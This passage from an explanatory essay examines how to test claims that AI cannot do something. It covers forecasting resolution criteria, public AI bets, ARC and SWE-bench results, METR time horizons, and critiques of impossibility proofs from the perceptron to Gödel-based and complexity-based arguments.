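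| AI's promise on the fluid equations is in doubt (Scientific American) | Beyond today's systems | About June 2026 | OpenAI published a Lean-checked proof with a smooth force in September; the unforced case awaits a missing certificate |
| These approaches offer no pathway to the Riemann hypothesis (Maynard) | Out of reach of one method | August 2026 | Possibly still true of those approaches; Alpöge and Claude used another |
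| People and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050 (Tao) | Not soon; a guess at a date | October 2026 | Alpöge released a proof the next month; the classical version has a certificate |
| AI has not proved a theorem that no human can prove (Buzzard) | Beyond today's systems, by a standard that may be untestable | Early 2026 | Unsettled; Masullo's draft may show that a human could prove Riemann |

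## Stating in advance what would prove the claim wrong

Much of the argument over Navier–Stokes was about whether a proof could use an outside force, and most people took a position on that only after OpenAI's announcement. Forecasters can avoid many such arguments by writing resolution criteria (the rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened) before anyone knows the result. Such criteria are hard to write because almost every choice of wording makes the claim easier or harder to refute.

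### From a sentence to a question

Some evidence supports the claim "AI will never have research judgement". METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked models to design new tests of AI ability and had its own researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. So the claim was true of the tested systems on at least one task, and a forecaster could reasonably ask how long that will last.

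"Research judgement" is too broad to test, since it covers choosing questions, dropping bad ideas and knowing which results to distrust. The sceptic and the forecaster need to agree on one task as a fair sample, such as designing tests of AI ability. They also need to say which systems count. After the Olympiad results, a claim about AI in general should cover unreleased systems too.

The next step is to set a threshold for success. "Useful" is a matter of opinion, but a panel can compare the AI's designs with those of working researchers. The amount of human help matters because a person who picks the best of 200 designs supplies much of the judgement the test was meant to measure. The number of attempts matters too. A system that succeeds one time in five will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89 per cent of the time, so a claim that AI can do something once needs a different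 rule from a claim that it can do it reliably.

Finally, "never" needs a date. If the date passes without a success, the sceptic was right about that period, but the claim about "never" remains open. With these choices made, the criteria might read:

> On or before 31 December 2028, one AI system, released or unreleased and with any software around it, writes 20 designs for new tests of AI ability from a two-page brief. It uses at most $10,000 of computing at list prices, and no person edits its designs or chooses among them. Five specialists with no stake in the outcome judge these designs mixed with 20 by working researchers, without knowing who wrote which. A design counts as useful if at least three of the five would build it. The claim is wrong if the AI produces at least as many useful designs as the researchers. If fewer than five of the researchers' designs are useful, the trial does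 not count. If nobody holds a valid trial by the deadline, the question is void.

The last two sentences cover cases that people often forget. A panel that rejects nearly everything would fail the AI whatever it wrote, and without the final sentence a sceptic could win because nobody ran the trial. The comparison is also fairly strict, since chance would make a system exactly as good as the researchers fail nearly half the time. The parties might therefore prefer to require only half as many useful designs from the AI as from the researchers.

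Criteria that are easy to check can fail to match what people meant. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) chose criteria based on three prominent AI companies because those companies publish verifiable revenue figures. Revenue is easier to check than a general sense of crisis, but many people would judge a crash first by share prices. A few words in the terms can also change which outcomes count. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. The terms, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count.

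### Scott Alexander's bet on image composition

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user wanted it on the fox. It lacked compositionality, which roughly means the ability to combine parts in the right arrangement. A commenter named Vitor told the blogger Scott Alexander that truly solving this seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI, and the two bet $100.

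*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, he and his opponent would give the best available image model five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

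Three months later Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had already won him the bet. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff grade the pictures. They accepted Imagen's pictures for only one of the five prompts. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the red basketball was closer to orange. In January 2024 they gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o got all five, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting one ball as red because the whole image had a yellow tint.

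So the written terms did not prevent a dispute, but they gave outsiders something definite to grade. They also showed that Alexander, though he won, had been much too optimistic about the timing in 2022, when he expected these problems to go away with "a few months of future research".

Gary Marcus conceded the bet but did not accept the conclusion, and in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he objected to Alexander describing the bet as a test of whether AI would "master" compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they or pictures made to match them could have entered the training data. Having a test's questions or answers in the training data is called contamination. Marcus also tried a new prompt with five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and GPT-4o failed four times in a row.

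Marcus is right that five prompts cannot establish mastery, especially when one good image in ten is enough to pass. But he offered no evidence that OpenAI had trained on these prompts, and he reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball, which DALL-E 2 would have been much less likely to manage. That suggests real, though incomplete, progress. He then forecast that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He found half a dozen in less than an hour in 2025, so a natural definition of "easy" would be finding half a dozen within an hour.

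### Bryan Caplan's economics exams

ChatGPT got a D on Bryan Caplan's autumn 2022 labour economics midterm at George Mason University. Caplan thought that new technologies nearly always fall short of their promises, and bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, that AI would not do much better for years. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett wins $500 if an AI of his choice gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. The AI takes each exam once. Caplan grades it as he would a student, and an A-minus counts as an A. Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace a flawed or unfairly graded exam.

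About three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100. Caplan gives an A for 60 or above, and the score would have been the fourth highest in his class. Barnett also graded the exam and gave it an A, though not by a huge margin, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan said he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years. He first suspected that his blog post about the exam had entered the training data, but knowledgeable friends told him there was no new data.

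Caplan then ran a better check for contamination by giving GPT-4 the midterm for a new course, which had no earlier exams. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reported in April that GPT-4 got 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class. Contamination is therefore an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

A bet can remain formally open long after the evidence has shifted both sides' views. Caplan changed his mind about the technology but did not concede, because he still saw a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning by luck. This was reasonable, since one or two exams did not settle a bet that required five out of six and ran until 2029.

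An A on these exams was also weaker evidence of economic understanding than it might seem. On a question about licensing car mechanics, GPT-4 got 3 points out of 10 because, Caplan wrote, it failed to apply basic supply and demand. Two days after Caplan's April post, the economist Steven Landsburg reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* that the model had scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his course at the University of Rochester. So the claim "AI can pass an undergraduate economics exam" could have resolved either way in the same week, depending on whose exam was used.

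### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a much broader bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. It covers ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, require AI to:

1. follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters;
2. do the same for a new novel;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts;
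4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
9. make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
10. turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

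Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027. The AI must do the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. If it fails at all three, Marcus wins even if it does the other seven.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. In an ordinary bet at those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91 per cent confident to expect to come out ahead. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result mostly decides which charities receive the money. According to the terms, the odds are a sign of Brundage's strong confidence, and readers should not infer anything about Marcus's from them. In an early copy of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave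 Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

Some of the tasks are defined more precisely than others. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, an amendment defined success as converting 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, but it left the limit on how much background reading a paper may require as "TBA". The book tasks have no such number, and a panel of judges will have broad discretion. The judges may also count a task as done if it was technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody had built the system. This stops Marcus from winning merely because no company cared about a task, but it requires the judges to decide whether a system that nobody built would have worked.

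As of December 2026, the bet has a year left. The Lean proofs from that autumn make the proof task look much more achievable than it did in 2024. OpenAI's mathematical results may also be relevant to the discovery task, but the judges would have to decide whether they are "Nobel-caliber" and how much human guidance is too much. Judging the books and screenplays depends even more on taste, so the outcome of the bet may well depend on the tasks that are hardest to judge.

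### The AI effect and moving the goalposts

People often stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine acquires it, which is known as the AI effect. In her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, critics said that it was not thinking. In the 1970s the computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet", a definition that no machine could ever meet.

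Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success after somebody has passed the original test. It is more specific than the AI effect, which can happen without it, because people may come to find chess unimpressive without having predicted that machines could not play it.

People who make optimistic claims about AI can also change their standards afterwards. Someone who promised general competence and then points to a narrow test score has lowered the standard for success. Alexander did something similar in September 2022 when he accepted pictures that did not meet his own terms, although he backed down after outsiders graded them.

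Sometimes, though, when a program passes a test, people learn that the test was a bad one. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, he admitted to the New York Times that he had been wrong to think chess required thought. This was a reasonable conclusion, because Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions and could do little else.

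### Chollet's distinction and the ARC tests

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more general version of this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), before LLMs passed most of the tests that later became famous. He distinguished skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If one student learns to solve a type of equation in an hour and another needs a thousand hours, the two may get the same exam mark, but the first is better at learning. The problem is worse with machines, because developers can increase a system's skill by adding training data or building in knowledge of the task.

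Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, his formula takes this form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)]

"Difficulty of generalising" measures how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. A system scores higher if it reaches a given level of skill on less familiar tasks with less knowledge and practice. Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that produce certain outputs. No general method can compute those lengths, so the formula helps people design tests but does not give them a usable score.

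His practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape or to continue a pattern past an obstacle. The puzzles require only basic concepts such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help much.

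LLMs did badly on the test for years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough, but noted that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and that passing the test did not amount to AGI. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent at 52 cents per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, checked that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The best AI systems at first scored in the low single digits, in per cent, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85 per cent in February 2026.

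A month later the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that have no instructions. The player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The new version is closer to Chollet's definition because it measures learning as it happens. People can solve every game. The highest score by a leading model at launch was 0.5 per cent, according to a revised version of the foundation's paper. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July.

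On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on its Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and attempts during a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the Provider Adapter used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model kept in view during a long game. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test. The foundation treated 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

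Both results are useful, but for different claims. To judge whether the model improved on its predecessors, it makes sense to hold the harness constant, so the relevant result is the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in under six months. But someone who said that no AI system could learn these games as well as people do would struggle to exclude the 99.9 per cent, since a model with its memory software is an AI system. If a forecast question about "scoring 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" had not named a harness, it could have resolved yes or no on the same day.

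Chollet published his definition and his objection to measuring skill alone in 2019, and work on the second ARC test began in 2022, well before o3 passed the first. This history counts against the charge that three ARC tests in a row amount to moving the goalposts. In 2024 he also gave a general stopping point, saying that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer make tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. Each ARC test is an attempt to find such tasks, so each one that AI passes is evidence that fewer remain. AI has improved on the tests so quickly that a forecaster should doubt that a fourth would remain unsolved for long.

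### Contamination and faulty tests

A good score can mislead even when the test is aimed at the right ability. AI companies cared a lot about one such test, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and a program then runs tests to check whether the change works.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions.

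Contamination raises scores, because a model can reproduce a fix from its training data instead of working one out, while faulty tests lower them. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, had faulty tests, so any score above roughly 84 per cent must include some of those problems. A model that has memorised the original fix is more likely to pass those tests than one that writes an equally good fix of its own. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and audited that too in 2026, since a replacement can have the same faults.

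Older benchmarks have similar limits. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a once-standard test of general knowledge, contain errors. A model therefore cannot score much above 93 per cent by answering correctly, and the test stopped distinguishing between leading models once they all scored around 90. If a forecast had used a resolution threshold of 95 per cent, a sceptic would have won because of errors in the answer key.

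### Tidy tasks and real work

Even a clean, correct test may consist of tasks much tidier than real work. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test while remaining useless for most purposes.

The current dispute centres on METR's measurements. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in programming, and measures how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. This puts very different models on one scale, from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The estimates are less certain at the upper end. Lee reports that METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and that adding or removing a single task might have moved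 the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

METR has been open about how its tasks differ from ordinary jobs. Witkin quotes its list in *Against the METR graph*: a program can score every task automatically, no task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and few carry heavy penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, because a model that cannot finish a tidy ten-hour task is unlikely to finish a messy one. But a model that can finish the tidy task may still fail at the messy one.

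In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam used figures from inside AI companies to estimate that AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had already warned that experts who know a field might work up to ten times faster than the people it timed, but that would not explain the whole difference. Naam also argued that the gap between the benchmark and real work was growing.

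His OpenAI figures come partly from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. It estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, the success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

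The 80 per cent requirement makes a large difference here. Tasks had to be as short as 16 minutes for agents to meet it, but agents succeeded almost half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Naam's figure is therefore a good guide to what researchers can hand over without checking, but it understates what an agent can sometimes do. The data also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in those choices. Such changes could also hide some of the progress, if researchers who trust the agents more give them harder work.

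On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's internal capability index had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly through its help to human researchers. So AI can speed up research considerably even if it fails at many long tasks on its own, and Naam's horizons do not measure that help. But the estimate concerns well-specified tasks. According to passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate.

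METR's second report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's report also included the failed test designs and another task in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

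METR's figure of a week and Naam's of 16 minutes can therefore both be right. They involve different tasks and, if METR's figure uses its usual 50 per cent standard, different success rates. To judge whether AI can write a large program to an exact specification, forecasters should rely more on METR's time horizons. The internal success rates, despite their faults, are more relevant to whether a company can leave its research to agents.

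### When a change of test is fair

People who change a test after AI has passed it may have learned something, or they may be protecting a claim that failed. Three questions can help tell which case it is.

An objection to a test that AI has passed is stronger if someone named the flaw beforehand. Chollet did so in 2019. Marcus told Alexander in June 2022 that success on particular prompts would not show a general ability, and GPT-4o succeeded on them three years later. METR published the differences between its tasks and real work long before Naam used them. A flaw found afterwards can still be real, as the SWE-bench audit shows, but it needs independent evidence, such as a correct solution that the test rejects.

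Do the critics concede the old claim? Marcus accepted that Alexander had won, and Hofstadter accepted that he had been wrong about chess.

The new test should be one that an AI could either pass or fail. The ARC-AGI-3 games meet this condition. People can solve them and the early models could not, so scores on them were informative. Buzzard's standard, a theorem "that no human can prove", does not meet it. Marcus's forecast about image failures partly meets it. An AI could prove the forecast wrong, but only if he and a critic agree before the end of 2027 on who will look for failures, for how long, and how many they need to find.

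## Checking a claim that rests on a proof or a principle

Some people who say that AI cannot do something do not rely on test results. They offer a mathematical proof, or a principle about minds and machines, and derive the limit from that. If the argument is sound and covers the machine in question, no later model will get round it, so a good proof deserves more weight than any number of failed tests. The mathematics in these arguments is often correct. The trouble usually lies in the step from the theorem to real machines, and five questions help to check it:

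1. Are the premises true of real systems? A theorem about machines that never make mistakes may not apply to machines that do.
2. Does the proof concern the worst case or the usual case? A type of problem can include a few instances that defeat every fast method, even if most of the instances people care about are easy.
3. Does it rule out only exact success, or good approximations too?
4. Does it cover one design or every possible design?
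5. Does it bind humans equally? If it does, it cannot explain why people can do something that machines can't.

Whether a proof supports a claim of impossibility often depends on the proof's assumptions and definitions. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists about twenty kinds of negative result. It notes that one, about whether people can interrupt a machine, holds only under limited assumptions, and that another, about predicting superhuman AI, depends on what "superhuman" means.

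The difference between worst and usual cases matters most for claims that a task needs too much computing. The best-known open question in this area, P versus NP, is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Yet *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits that a yes would bring, without breaking cryptographic codes. Cryptographers design codes to be hard to break in the typical case, whereas no one designs delivery routes or timetables to be hard to work out.

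### What a single-layer perceptron cannot compute

The clearest example of a sound impossibility proof concerns the perceptron, a simple neural network from the 1950s. Its most basic form is a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts w₁, w₂ and b.

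"Exclusive or" (XOR) is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. For a single unit to compute it, four inequalities must hold at once:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | What the single unit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b ≤ 0, −b is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be greater than zero. But the last row requires it to be at most zero, so no choice of weights can satisfy all four inequalities, regardless of training time or computer speed.

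A hidden layer, a set of units between the inputs and the output, removes the problem. One hidden unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0, which happens if at least one input is 1. A second outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0, which happens only if both inputs are 1. The final unit subtracts the second result and 0.5 from the first, and outputs 1 if the total is positive. It gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows, as XOR requires.

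The theorem rules out only getting all four rows right, and a single unit can still get three. This partial success shrinks as the number of inputs grows. On parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s is odd, the best single unit with 100 inputs is right only about 54 per cent of the time.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more than the two-input case in *Perceptrons* (1969). Their perceptrons had a first layer of fixed detectors, each covering part of an image, and one adjustable unit that weighed the detectors' results. Their results include two theorems that still hold. The first is that such a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one detector covers every point in the image. The second is that if there is a fixed limit on how many points each detector covers, the perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is in one connected piece once the image is large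 enough.

Minsky and Papert proved limits on single-layer perceptrons, but they had no such theorem about networks with several adjustable layers. Their intuitive judgement was that the extension would be sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took their book, *Perceptrons*, as proof that neural networks were a dead end. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) separates two readings of the book. The narrow reading is that single-layer perceptrons cannot represent certain functions, which is correct. The broader reading is that even multi-layer networks could not represent more complex functions at any practical size, which Minsky and Papert had not proved. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method for training hidden layers, and XOR was one of the tasks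 their networks learned.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The perceptron theorem covers one design. The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books of 1989 and 1994, wanted a proof that covers every computer. They started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that proves statements about whole numbers follows fixed rules, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system, F.
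2. If F includes basic arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a sentence, G, that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.
3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then F cannot prove G. If it could, F could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that G is false.
4. A human mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
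5. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot. The same reasoning works against any machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mathematician.

Turing had answered an early form of this argument in 1950. He accepted that every particular machine has such limits, but objected that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has none. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they should not be too pleased when a machine does. He also argued that outwitting one machine does not mean outwitting all machines, because another machine may be able to answer a question that the first could not.

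Step 4 contains the main flaw. The mathematician can see that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. The argument assumes that F matches her own reasoning, so she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent. In their summary of the debate in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) say a core objection is that people cannot be certain of this. For example, Gottlob Frege, a careful logician, spent years on a system that Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 was inconsistent.

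Penrose replied that individual slips do not matter, because mathematicians correct them and can agree on which methods are beyond doubt. He may be right, but Gödel's theorem does not establish this about people, and machines can correct slips too. The same kind of argument also applies to people. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley pointed out that Lucas could not consistently assert a sentence such as "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everyone else can see that it is true. This does not show that Lucas was worse at mathematics than his readers.

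The argument from Gödel's theorem also fits real AI systems badly. The theorem is about consistent systems, and an LLM contradicts itself fairly often, so the theorem does not directly limit what an LLM can output. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that such theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine can show if it isn't expected to be infallible. When an LLM writes proofs in Lean, the theorem does apply to Lean, but it has not got in the way of the results mathematicians wanted.

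The Lucas–Penrose argument still has supporters. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) puts it first among the challenges to the view that the mind is a computer. The argument's conclusion could be true, since the brain might use some physical process that no computer can imitate, as Penrose suspects. But Gödel's theorem cannot show that it does, so the claim would need evidence from physics or neuroscience.

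### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Even if a computer could in principle behave like a human, finding the right program might take too much work. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove this for programs that learn from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how humans behave in them. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program certainly exists. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

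Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation that takes up to n binary digits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in s. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The program only has to beat chance by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia also does not have to succeed every time.

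The proof works by contradiction. If a fast learning method for this task existed, one could use it to solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. That problem gives examples of inputs and yes-or-no outputs, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every output or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One could find out which is true by running the learning method several times, testing the resulting programs on new examples, and checking whether the best one beats chance. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, meaning that the work needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. So the fast learning method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and call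 such systems "decoys".

The proof is flawed because Perfect-vs-Chance allows almost any pattern of inputs and outputs, while Dr Ingenia's data are supposed to record human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof works only if the learning method must handle every pattern that a fast program could generate. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail on artificial patterns, such as the output of a function that cryptographers designed to look random. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

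Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to recognise the photographs, yet in 2012 a neural network did. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. The mistake is to treat every case of a hard general problem as hard. For example, the general problem of satisfying a set of logical conditions is intractable as far as anyone knows, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition involves only two terms (a version called 2-SAT).

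The actual performance of LLMs also supports this conclusion. When a person writes, the text so far is a situation and the next word is a behaviour. Language models predict that word far better than chance, even after thousands of words, which would be very surprising if human writing were as hard to learn as the worst patterns in the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues expect the resemblance between models and people to break down under rigorous tests, and in many tests it does. But their theorem concerns a much weaker standard, doing slightly better than chance, so it cannot explain why systems that meet this standard still fall short of people.

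A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a reason why that behaviour is hard to learn. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Some image-recognition networks learn quickly because their design suits natural images. Children presumably have useful biases too, or they could not learn to talk from the speech they hear. Guerzhoy adds that a physical process on Earth did produce creatures with human language. If no feasible process can do so, then either an extraordinarily unlikely event happened here or the usual assumptions about intractable problems are wrong. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, so this does not show that a company could do it with far fewer resources. Guerzhoy says he has not proved that human behaviour is feasible to learn.

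### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a broader claim, that mathematics rules out AGI. Rapaport objected that in their 2023 book they claimed AGI was logically impossible but showed only that it was impossible in practice. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the case and answer two common replies in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, dated 9 October.

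They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from "complex systems". A complex system, such as the human organism in its natural and social environment, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. They hold that every algorithm a computer runs implements a mathematical model. They argue that nobody can build an adequate model of a complex system, so no computer will reproduce the intelligence that such a system generates. Faster hardware would not help, because the model would still be missing.

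The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average for one case over a long enough time is the same as the average across all possible cases. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps playing will win about half the rounds. A win and a loss multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5 per cent a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have on average about $13,000, because a few are enormously rich, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

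Machine-learning developers choose the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data and hope that its error will be similar in use. Statistical theory guarantees this only if the situations in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that because human life is non-ergodic, the two distributions will always differ, so good results in training guarantee nothing about later performance.

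One reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system. This relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, proposed by the physicist David Deutsch in 1985, which holds that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that even if it is true, a simulation would need the equations and exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody can obtain. They also argue that a perfect simulation of one brain would give only one path through an open world, not a model that predicts that world. They stress that, as materialists, they think the mind is entirely physical.

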